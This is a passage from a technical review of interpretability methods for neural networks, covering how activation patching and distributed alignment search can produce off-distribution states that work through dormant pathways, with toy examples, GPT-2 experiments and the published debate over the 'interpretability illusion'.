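| Intervention | What it does to the state | Model | States compared |
|---|---|---|---|
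| Mean-difference patching | Adds the difference between the average states of two conditions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, every layer | 100 contexts at four token positions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Replaces the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 |
| DAS | Swaps a learned subspace | Alpaca, on the price task of Wu and colleagues | 1,000 |

They paired each intervened state with a natural state that the intervention was supposed to reproduce. For DAS, this natural state comes from an input on which the variables already have the values that the swap should create. They plotted the natural and intervened states along the first two principal components, the directions in which the combined data vary most.

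Grant and colleagues also computed the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. In the two-state example, copying h1 for all four pairs gives (1,1), (−1,1), (1,−1) and (−1,−1), each a quarter of the time. Half of these states are natural and can stay in place, while the other half have to move by 2, so the distance is 1. In real data, two samples of natural states also differ by chance, so the researchers compared each result with a baseline distance between natural states only.

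They found that all three kinds of intervention produced states that diverged from the natural ones, and they describe such shifts as common. The plots for mean-difference patching come from layer 10, which had the smallest distance of any layer, so the choice of layer doesn't exaggerate the effect. For the autoencoder, the distance measures reconstruction error rather than the effect of a swap, because a reconstruction is meant to return the same state. The earth mover's distance covers every dimension of the state, so it can be large because of directions that later layers don't use.

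Other measurements suggest that the size of the shift varies a lot between interventions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied steering, which adds a vector to the state to push the output in a chosen direction. In one setting with a Qwen model, the effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change and produced 54% of the study's reference effect. In another with a Llama model, they were 26 times as long and produced 82%. Vectors of natural length had very little effect.

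*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports much smaller shifts in Gemma 3. After patching, steering or adding noise, the state's cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.99 and its length changed by at most 10%. The paper concludes that its interventions stay within natural variation. In a control, patching one token position at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence, while patching the next position, where the states were about as similar before patching, recovered −1.4%. If patching merely disrupted the model, both positions should have shown an effect.

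Cosine similarity and length are weak tests for detecting a new combination of ordinary activation values. Suppose the two-state network has a third activation that is always 100. The natural states (100,1,1) and (100,−1,−1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9996. The patched state (100,−1,1) has the same length as the base (100,1,1) and a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with it, so it passes both tests even though no input produces it. In Gemma 3, most pairs of natural states had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a large shared component may hide differences there too.

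### Divergence that makes no difference

Grant and colleagues call a patched state divergent if it lies outside S_K, the set of natural states for the class K that the intervention was meant to produce. Whether this divergence matters depends on what the later computation does with the patched state.

Let ψ be the later computation and X the natural states under study. A change v is in the behavioral null-space of ψ if

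ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

Their slides illustrate this with a matrix whose rows are (1,−1) and (2,−2). Multiplying it by v = (1,1) gives (0,0), so adding v to any state leaves the product unchanged, however far the new state is from the natural ones. Disconnected directions, which vary with the input but don't affect later computation, belong to this null-space.

A patched state can also be harmless because it stays on the same side of a decision boundary. Grant and colleagues call a subspace behaviorally binary if later computation depends only on the signs of its coordinates. In symbols, with z for the coordinates of state h in that subspace,

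sign(z) = sign(z′) implies f(h) = f(h′).

Suppose two activations vary together, with natural states (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), and the output depends only on the sign of the second. Copying 0.5 into the state (3, 1.5) gives (3, 0.5). No input produces this state, but the second activation is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

The change in this example, (0, −1), isn't in the null-space, because adding it to the other natural state, (1, 0.5), gives (1, −0.5) and reverses the sign. The null-space therefore doesn't contain every harmless divergence, as Grant and colleagues point out.

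They turn the null-space condition into a practical test:

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that are closest to the patched state.
2. Fit a flat surface through them with principal component analysis, and project the patched state onto it.
3. Take the difference between the patched state and its projection as the divergence v.
4. Add v to a range of natural states and record the largest change in the output.
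5. Call v harmless if that change is below a chosen tolerance.

In the two-state example, the patched state (−1,1) should belong to V = 0, where the only natural state is (−1,−1), so v is (0,2). If the network computes its output from h1 alone, adding v has no effect and the test returns "harmless". If the network also contains u, adding v to (−1,−1) activates u and the test returns "harmful". Grant and colleagues stress that the test is only an approximation, and its result depends on which natural states the evaluator tries.

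The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which analyzes models that score the responses of language models, uses a cruder rule. It measures how far a patched activation is from the average natural one, scaled by the natural spread, and flags distances above 2. A flagged patch counts as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and as pernicious otherwise. A large effect is a poor sign of harm, because a correct swap should have a large effect when the two inputs call for different outputs. The cutoff of 2 is also very low for activations with many dimensions. By the library's formula, a typical natural state in a 100-dimensional normal distribution is at a distance of about 10.

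### Divergence that activates a dormant pathway

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway" (referred to here as a dormant pathway), meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but affects behavior after the intervention. Examples are u and the rule in the XOR network that flips the output only when both activations disagree with the input. A learned subspace can also depend on a dormant pathway if it combines a direction that later layers ignore with one along which activations never vary on natural inputs.

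Their main example is a small circuit with four inputs, x1 to x4, and three units:

- Unit 1 is ReLU(0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.5x4 − 0.5).
- Unit 2 is ReLU(x2 − 0.5).
- Unit 3 is ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4).

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. The natural states of class A are (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0), and those of class B are (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the class B states to turn them into class A:

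| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1,0,1,0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,0) after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,0,1,1) after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both class B states, but on (0,0,1,0) it succeeds only by activating unit 3, which no natural state activates. Removing unit 3 would not change how the network classifies any natural state, but it would cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 50%.

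As further evidence, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, which contains the natural class A states and all their weighted averages. Unit 3 then turns off and the score is no longer positive, so they conclude that the divergence caused the original effect. But the projection lands on (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural class A states, and the circuit gives this point a score of 0. It also gives the other patched state a score of 0 after projection, although that state had relied only on unit 1. An average of natural states can therefore be a state that the network never produces by itself, just like a patched state. Removing unit 3 and rerunning the patch is a cleaner test of whether the divergence caused the effect.

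A divergence can also have no visible effect in the contexts an evaluator tries but change the output in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change. Formally, the change is in the null-space for a set of contexts C1 but not for a larger set C.

They extend the circuit with a context value c and a third class, C. Class A's score is the sum of units 1 and 2 and half of unit 3, class B's score is always 0.25, and class C's score is unit 3 + c − 1. Ties go to the class that comes first in the alphabet. For the patched state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), only unit 3 is active, at 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The circuit therefore outputs A unless c exceeds 0.75, in which case it outputs C. On natural states, C can win only if c exceeds 1.25.

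An evaluator who always sets c to 0 would see the patch succeed every time. If c were uniform between 0 and 1, the patch would succeed 75% of the time, while the circuit would still classify every natural state correctly. The intervention distribution therefore affects whether the evaluator notices the problem. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing interventions in varied contexts, though they accept that nobody can test every context.

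### Harm depends on the claim

The same divergence can undermine one claim without affecting another. In their slides, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" computational pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. In the two-state network that reads h2, copying h1 from (−1,−1) into (1,1) changes the output from 1 to 0. This supports the claim that an intervention on h1 can switch the output off, but not the claim that the network uses h1 to decide on its output, because the network doesn't use h1 that way on ordinary inputs.

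Liu and Chen (2026) make the same distinction in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* for researchers who only want to control a model. If a researcher claims that changing a subspace is sufficient to change behavior, it may not matter that the change works through computation the model doesn't otherwise use.

Even divergence in the null-space can matter. In the matrix example, adding (1,1) leaves the result unchanged because the added contributions cancel, 1 with −1 in the first row and 2 with −2 in the second. This is harmless for a claim about the result of the multiplication, but not for a claim about the individual contributions, which have all changed. A researcher may also want to move a state along a null-space direction to check that doing so has no effect.

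Grant and colleagues infer that no complete list of harmless divergences can exist without ranking some scientific claims above others. An evaluator can always make a harmful divergence harmless by weakening the claim so that it allows the divergence. An evaluator who reports IIA therefore has to state whether the score is evidence about the network's ordinary processing or only about what happens after a swap.

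### Training the swap to reproduce natural states

DAS learns from outputs alone, so its training objective treats all patched states that lead to the right answer equally. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss also penalizes patched states for differing from natural ones. It comes from *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025), which compares two networks by copying parts of their states into each other. Grant wanted a method that could also work when one of the two is a brain. Researchers may have recordings of a brain's activity but usually can't patch it and observe the resulting behavior. They can still compare a proposed patched state with recorded states that have the right variable values.

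For each training pair, the method works as follows:

1. Use the high-level model to work out which values all the variables should have after the swap.
2. Find natural inputs on which the variables have those values, run the network on them and average the resulting states. This average is the counterfactual latent vector, h_CL.
3. Perform the swap with the current alignment map, which gives the patched state ĥ.
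4. Compute the CL loss, which is ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL).
5. Multiply it by a weight ε, add the usual DAS loss and adjust the alignment map by gradient descent.

In the two-state example with base (1,1) and source (−1,−1), the target is (−1,−1). Copying h1 gives (−1,1), which is a distance of 2 from the target and has a cosine similarity of 0 with it. The loss is therefore 2. Swapping along the diagonal direction, (1,1)/√2, gives the target and a loss of −0.5, the lowest possible value. Training with the CL loss would therefore favor the diagonal, which never activates u.

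This has drawbacks. Swapping along the diagonal scores 1 both in the network that reads h1 and in the one that reads h2. The two activations always change together on natural inputs, so an evaluator can separate them only by creating a state that the network doesn't produce. The method also has no target if the variables never take the required combination of values. When it averages several natural states, the average can be a poor target, as (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) would be for class A in the three-unit circuit.

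Grant and colleagues first added the loss to Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task. The original data contained few inputs with exactly the right combination of values, so they generated a matching input for every training pair. With a small ε, the earth mover's distance fell while IIA stayed the same or rose slightly. So DAS's accuracy on this task didn't depend on all of the divergence it had produced.

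They then modified the loss for a simpler setting. Swapping one variable leaves the rest of the base state unchanged, so the original loss also penalizes differences from h_CL that are unrelated to the variables. The modified loss projects ĥ and h_CL onto each variable's subspace and sums the losses for these projections. It holds the projected target fixed during each update so that training can't lower the loss by moving the target toward the patched state.

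The artificial states for this experiment had two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The two meaningful values placed each state in one of ten classes on a two-by-five grid, and a small network learned to name the class. Grant and colleagues trained alignments either on outputs or on the modified CL loss alone, and tested them on data that included classes left out of training:

| Training loss | Earth mover's distance along the two meaningful dimensions | IIA |
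|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

The CL loss reduced the divergence by 78%, while IIA rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, so an evaluator who looked only at IIA would have seen almost no difference between the two alignments.

The difference mattered more on unfamiliar states. Grant and colleagues divided eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, then trained an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. Training with the CL loss gave a higher IIA than training on outputs. Across 30 training runs, those with more divergence on the training group had a lower IIA on the test group. In a linear fit, IIA falls by 3.4 percentage points for each increase of 0.1 in the earth mover's distance, and the fit accounts for 73% of the variation.

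That relationship is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of divergence. The 30 runs aren't independent, because they come from two groups of classes, five random seeds and three combinations of losses. The choice of loss could also affect IIA apart from its effect on divergence. The errors around the line are strongly skewed, which suggests that a few runs with unusually low scores influence the fit.

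### Less divergence doesn't always mean less harm

The CL loss reduces every kind of divergence it measures, harmful or not. A large change along a direction that later layers ignore can add a lot to the original loss without affecting the output, while a small change along a direction they are sensitive to can do serious damage. For example, if u were ReLU(100 × (h2 − h1 − 0.1)), it would still be 0 on both natural states, but a patched state in which h2 exceeds h1 by only 0.13 would raise it to 3.

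Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that dormant pathways stay inactive, and that they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. Liu and Chen add that distance from natural states isn't a reliable way to tell which successful interventions depend on dormant pathways. The modified loss has not been tested outside simple artificial settings.

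Another approach is to restrict interventions to natural states from the start. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the natural states, moves along coordinates on that surface and converts the result back into activations. If the natural states formed a circle, a straight path between two opposite points would pass through the empty center, whereas this method would follow the circle. Every intermediate state lies on the fitted surface, but it is natural only where the surface is accurate. Like the CL loss, the method can't separate two quantities that always change together on natural inputs.

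## How a subspace patch can work through a dormant pathway

A swap can activate a dormant pathway even in a network that only adds and multiplies, with no unit like u that turns on past a threshold. This happens when the swapped direction mixes a direction that later computation ignores with one along which activations never vary. The 2023 blog post *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* introduced an example, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) extended it with experiments on language models. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion, but the developers of DAS reject that label.

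### A network with three hidden units

The example network takes a number x and computes three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. Its output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The unit h1 is a disconnected direction, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The unit h2 is a dormant direction, because it would change the output if it weren't always 0. Only h3 carries x from the input to the output.

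Suppose the high-level model has one variable, which holds x. With base input 1 and source input 5, swapping that variable should change the output from 1 to 5. The hidden states are (1,0,1) for the base and (5,0,5) for the source. Copying h3 from the source into the base gives (1,0,5) and an output of 5, as predicted. Copying h1 and h2 instead gives (5,0,1), and the output stays at 1.

Now suppose an evaluator swaps the single direction (1,1,0)/√2:

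1. The source state minus the base state is (4,0,4).
2. The component of this difference along the direction is 4/√2.
3. Multiplying the direction by 4/√2 gives a change of (2,2,0).
4. Adding the change to the base state gives (3,2,1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The same happens for any base x and source x′. The patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′, so patching this direction gives an IIA of 1, just as patching h3 does. Yet the patch changes only h1 and h2, and copying both in full from the source does not change the output.

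In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) give h2 a weight of −2 and use the direction (1,−1,0)/√2. This is the same example with the sign of h2 reversed.

### Why the mixture works

Let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Any mixture of the two with length 1 has the form

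v = d cos α + m sin α.

Since the activations don't vary along m, the difference along v comes entirely from d and equals (d·Δ) cos α. The patch adds this amount of v to the base state, which moves the state along m by

(d·Δ) cos α sin α.

Movement along m affects later computation, but movement along d does not. The patch therefore has no effect at α = 0, where it copies a real difference but only along d, or at α = 90°, where there is no difference to copy. The product cos α sin α is largest at 45°, where it equals one half, so Makelov and colleagues expect the strongest patches of this kind to contain equal parts of d and m.

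In the three-unit network, half of the difference of 4 reaches h2, and the weight of 2 turns that 2 into an increase of 4 in the output. If the weight were 1, the output would rise only to 3, and no other mixture of h1 and h2 could raise it higher. If the weight were 4, an angle of 15° would be enough to raise the output to 5.

Makelov and colleagues call a subspace of any dimension causally disconnected if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. They call it dormant if copying its values between natural inputs almost never matters, but some other value would substantially change the output. A patch on a larger subspace can also work through a disconnected subspace paired with a dormant one, since adding directions that barely vary changes the patch little.

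The size of the change doesn't reveal the problem. In the example, the change (2,2,0) is half as long as the natural difference, (4,0,4). Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a swap along one direction can never change the state by more than the full difference between source and base.

### Name position in GPT-2 small

The first experiment uses a task that MIB later included, in which GPT-2 small has to choose the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second to the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Heads in later layers, called name movers, use this information to copy the other name.

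The MLP of layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute little. An MLP expands a token's state into a larger set of activations, and a matrix W_out turns these into an update to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, W_out turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected from the output, whatever the model has learned.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in these MLP activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained on several hundred pairs and tested on new names, objects, places and a new sentence template. The base and source in each test pair differed only in the order of the two names, so every patch should have changed the answer to the repeated name.

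They measured the logit difference, which is the model's output score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. A decrease of 100% means that the two names are tied, and a larger decrease means that the model prefers the repeated name. They also reported how often the patch changed the prediction:

| What they patched | Average decrease in logit difference | Predictions changed |
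|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that W_out reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that W_out ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that the name movers ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

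The MLP results resemble those of the three-unit network. Patching along the direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, but copying all the MLP activations slightly strengthens that preference. The direction has one part that doesn't affect W_out's output and one that does, and patching either part alone has little effect. The first part distinguishes the two name orders much better than the second, and the two have similar lengths (about 0.65 and 0.75), as the 45° result predicts. Patching along the full direction also makes the MLP write a strong position signal to the residual stream, whereas it ordinarily writes a weak one in the opposite direction.

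The problem also occurs with larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activations lowered the logit difference by 62% and changed 13% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues split each basis vector into the part that affects W_out's output and the part that doesn't, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by all the parts. Although this subspace contains the original one, patching it lowered the logit difference by only 17% and changed only 2% of predictions. Copying more information made the patch less effective, just as copying both h1 and h2 does in the small network.

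An experiment with random weights is probably the best evidence that the direction doesn't reflect anything the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. They kept the real MLP in place and added only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the one in the real MLP. They concluded that the direction exists because of where the MLP is in the network, not because of the information it contains.

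The direction in the residual stream passes most of these checks. Removing the part that the name movers ignore reduces its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with one computed from the name movers' attention instead of learned from outputs, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified write different values along the direction for the two name orders. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that this direction also has a larger effect than copying the whole state.

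### Changing a fact with a patch or an edit

The second experiment uses facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls correctly. For example, a successful patch from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Makelov and colleagues chose 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. For each pair, they trained a separate DAS direction in the MLP activations at the last token of the subject.

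These patches often changed the answer, but copying all the MLP activations had a negligible effect. The patches stopped working after the researchers removed the part of the direction that W_out ignores. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with this ignored part and about 0.4 with the part that W_out reads.

A patch of this kind is closely related to a rank-one edit, which changes a fact by adding a matrix of the form abᵀ to W_out. The best-known method for choosing a and b is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Let u_b and u_s be the MLP activations for the base and source. Patching along v changes the MLP's output by

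(v·(u_s − u_b)) W_out v.

An edit makes the same change on the base prompt if a equals this expression and b·u_b = 1. In the three-unit network, for example, the evaluator can raise the weight of h1, which previously had no effect on the output, from 0 to 4. The output for x = 1 becomes 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. Unlike a patch, the edit also applies to every other input, so the output for x = 2 becomes 10. ROME chooses b to keep such changes small for typical activations. When Makelov and colleagues replaced their patches with the equivalent edits in GPT-2 XL, the effect on predictions was almost the same.

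They also started from ROME edits and looked for a similar intervention on a single direction. This intervention sets part of the activation to zero instead of copying a value, and its direction can have any length. From layer 20 to layer 35, it closely resembled the edit on every measure they used. When they removed the part of the direction that W_out ignores, the intervention again had almost no effect, moving less than 0.1% of the available probability to the new answer.

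Dormant pathways can explain why an edit to a fact can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to store it, as Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Makelov and colleagues don't fault an edit for using a dormant pathway, because an edit is meant to change the model. But it is a mistake to infer from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find these directions wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate a variable through the residual stream. Suppose an early component writes the variable along a direction r, and a later one reads it. The MLP in between then needs two directions in its activations:

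1. One that W_out turns into r. The MLP has four times as many activations as the residual stream has dimensions, and W_out has full rank, so such a direction always exists. If the MLP plays no part in the task, the activations should barely vary along it.
2. One that W_out ignores but that distinguishes the variable's values. The MLP receives the variable as part of its input, so its activations will usually carry some information about it, including in the dimensions that W_out ignores.

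The first claim follows from linear algebra. The second depends on how much information the MLP's nonlinear function preserves. Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by comparing the geometry of activations before the function with their geometry afterwards in the ignored dimensions. They measured the geometry using inner products between differences of activations, with 250,000 data points per layer. A linear fit between the inner products before and after the function explained about 80% or more of the variation in every layer except the first.

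This makes it likely that many MLPs contain such a direction, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is or how often DAS returns that direction instead of a better one. The experiments cover only two tasks. Makelov and colleagues add in the conference version that the effect seems to be strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

### The argument that a correct direction can fail the same test

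In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but consider these directions discoveries about distributed representations, not illusions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference paper. They first test h3 in the three-unit network the way GPT-2 was tested, by removing the ignored part of a direction and checking whether the patch still works.

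The output weights are (0,2,1), so changes perpendicular to that vector don't affect the output. One such change is (0,−1,2), where the effects of h2 and h3 cancel. The vector for h3, (0,0,1), has a component in this direction. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shortened vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. By this measure, even the h3 direction, which is obviously correct, counts as an illusion.

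The result depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as patching the subspace that this vector spans, which requires rescaling. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make h3 look even worse. In fact, patching along (0,2,1)/√5 gives 5, so h3 passes. But the direction through the dormant unit passes too, because removing its ignored part leaves a multiple of the same vector. The table shows this for base 1 and source 5:

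| Direction | Patched state | Output | Output after removing the ignored part | The same after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1), which is h3 | (1,0,5) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1,1,0)/√2 | (3,2,1) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| (1,0,1)/√2 | (5,0,5) | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Without rescaling, all three directions lose most of their effect, and the one that uses the dormant unit loses the least. With rescaling, none of them loses any effect. The test can't identify the misleading direction in either case, so the reply's main point is still correct despite the error in its footnote.

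The test works on GPT-2's MLP because the true route bypasses the MLP. We can imitate this by treating h1 and h2 as a component and h3 as a connection that bypasses it. Within this component, the output depends only on h2, so removing the ignored part of (1,1,0)/√2 leaves only the h2 direction. Patching h2 leaves the output at 1. The test now correctly flags the original direction, but only because we chose to treat h3 as separate from the component.

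Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which directions count as disconnected or dormant depends on the choice of coordinates. They describe the same hidden layer with three new coordinates, along (1,1,0), (−1,1,−2) and (−1,1,1). The first carries x to the output, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant, so h3 is now the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. They defend the original coordinates by arguing that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work in real models, so coordinates that combine them would give less natural explanations. This assumption is reasonable for GPT-2, where the architecture separates the MLP from the residual stream, but it doesn't follow from the definitions of "disconnected" and "dormant".

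### The argument that real representations include ignored directions

Wu and colleagues also argue that a faithful representation will usually have a part that doesn't affect later layers. Natural inputs move the activations along certain directions, and there is no reason to expect all of this movement to be in dimensions that affect the output of W_out. In the three-unit network, the natural states lie on the line (x,0,x), so the disconnected unit h1 varies too. The direction along this line, (1,0,1)/√2, is the only one in the table whose patched state occurs on an ordinary input, yet it loses the most when we remove the part that has no effect on the output without rescaling.

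This is a good reason not to reject a subspace merely because it has a large ignored part. But Makelov and colleagues make the narrower objection that their patches need the ignored part to work. The ignored variation along (1,0,1)/√2 accompanies a change in h3 that ordinary inputs also produce, whereas the ignored variation along (1,1,0)/√2 causes a change in h2 that they never produce.

Wu and colleagues add that interchange interventions stay within the states that natural inputs produce. That isn't true in the table, where the misleading patch gives (3,2,1), which is off the line of natural states. The correct patch, which copies h3, gives (1,0,5), which is also off the line, so this criterion doesn't distinguish the two patches either.

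The recommendation to use the residual stream has a similar weakness. Makelov and colleagues favour it because all information at a token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. In the conference version, they also say that a direction in such a bottleneck can't be both causal and dormant. But the hidden layer of the three-unit network is also a bottleneck, and it contains h2, which is both. In GPT-2 small, every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component, which makes a strong effect of this kind less likely. However, the three name movers read only a quarter of the stream's dimensions, so a weaker effect is still possible.

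### The argument about training and evaluation

In their reply, Wu and colleagues emphasize that the MLP direction for name position changed only 4.2% of predictions, while GPT-2 answers about 92% of the sentences correctly. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiment, with 200 training pairs, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activations, so anyone who relied on IIA would have correctly chosen the residual stream.

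They also object to the logit difference as a measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the probability has barely changed. This is a fair criticism of averaging percentage changes, because sentences with a tiny initial difference can dominate the average. But the typical difference in this task is about 3.5, which gives the correct name a probability of 97%, counting only the two names. A 46.7% decrease in the difference lowers that probability to about 87%, which is a substantial change for one direction in one component.

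A low IIA also doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads write and read the position signal, so patching one component may shift the output without reversing it. In the reply by Wu and colleagues, each attention head in layer 8 had an IIA of 0% alone, but the heads together reached almost 50%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across heads rather than absent. By the same standard, the MLP's 4% can't rule out a contribution. But the 4% is hard to explain as ordinary use of the MLP, because the MLP's output scored 0%, and its activations can affect the rest of the model only through that output. With scores this low, the difference could be partly noise.

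Wu and colleagues also warn that plots of activations can't show causation, because a neuron can correlate strongly with a concept but have little effect on the task. This limits what we can conclude from the finding that the ignored part separates the two name orders. The warning doesn't affect the patching results in the GPT-2 table or the experiment with random weights, which the reply doesn't discuss.

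The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction needs to match only a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer, and that it probably wouldn't work on other facts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how DAS performs with many training pairs and separate test data. It can still support the link to rank-one edits, since an edit also targets one fact at a time. The name-position experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names and a new template.

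### What remains in dispute

Both sides place the name-position variable in the residual stream after layer 8, find that DAS can locate it there, and expect directions like (1,1,0)/√2 to be common in MLPs. They disagree about whether such a direction is a real part of the network's computation.

Wu and colleagues show that we can describe the three-unit network as computing x − x + x. The state along (1,1,0)/√2 contributes x to the output, the state along (−1,1,0)/√2 contributes −x, and h3 contributes another x. With base 1 and source 5, swapping the first state gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Swapping the second gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, which the network also returns. Every swap of these coordinates therefore supports the description with two cancelling copies of x. They argue that a set of interventions can be compatible with several correct high-level models, and that the method gives no way to choose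 between them.

Makelov and colleagues also recognize this description, but they doubt that networks often contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their argument is weaker than it seems, because the cancellation doesn't require a coincidence. Whenever a disconnected and a dormant direction exist, their sum and difference form a cancelling pair. For the same reason, finding such a pair is poor evidence that training created it for the task. The random MLP had learned nothing about names and still contained a direction that worked, which supports this point.

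So a successful patch on the MLP shows that intervening there can change the answer, but not that the MLP ordinarily passes the position of the repeated name to later layers. IIA alone can't answer this kind of question, since (1,1,0)/√2 and h3 both get a perfect score in the three-unit network.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid these directions by looking for subspaces that carry little information about one another, instead of ones that maximize the effect of a patch. In the three-unit network, this would rule out (1,1,0)/√2, because its value determines both h1 and h3. It would also rule out h3, whose value determines h1. The direction (1,0,1)/√2 would remain, since nothing varies perpendicular to it. Patching along this direction would produce only natural states, but the method wouldn't show that the output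 depends on h3 and not on h1. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats the disconnected-and-dormant mixture as a special case of a more general problem with learned alignments.

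## Why trained subspaces score higher than the mechanism warrants

In the GPT-2 experiment on name position, swapping one learned direction of the residual stream had a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream, even though the whole stream includes everything the direction carries. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute such results to DAS training, which selects directions for their effect on the output. Some directions have a larger effect than any signal the network normally carries at that site.

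That problem arises even when the alignment map is a rotation. *Parasite Features* shows that a slightly more flexible linear map can also connect two unrelated parts of a network's computation. Both papers are preprints from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. An older result shows that unrestricted non-linear maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

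Let z be the model's output score for the source's answer minus its score for the base's answer. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state at the patched site, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the state at that site. If we approximate the later computation as linear over the size of the swap, adding a vector v to the state changes z by w·v.

Swapping a unit direction d adds (d·Δ)d to the base state. Its effect is therefore

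e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ) = dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d.

Averaging over pairs replaces wΔᵀ with its mean, E[wΔᵀ]. Since d stands on both sides, only the symmetric part of this matrix matters, where sym A = ½(A + Aᵀ). With

M = sym E[wΔᵀ],

the mean effect of swapping d is dᵀMd. Copying the whole state adds Δ itself, so its mean effect is E[w·Δ]. This equals the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries.

Now take any complete set of perpendicular unit directions d₁ to dₙ. The trace of a matrix doesn't depend on the coordinates, so

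e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = tr M = the effect of copying the whole state.

If one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the effects of the other directions must add up to a negative number. Swapping those directions would push the output back toward the base input's answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions. Let Δ = (1,0) and w = (1,1). M then has the rows (1, ½) and (½, 0). The largest and smallest effects of any single direction are the eigenvalues of M, 1.207 and −0.207:

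| What the evaluator swaps | Change to the state | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
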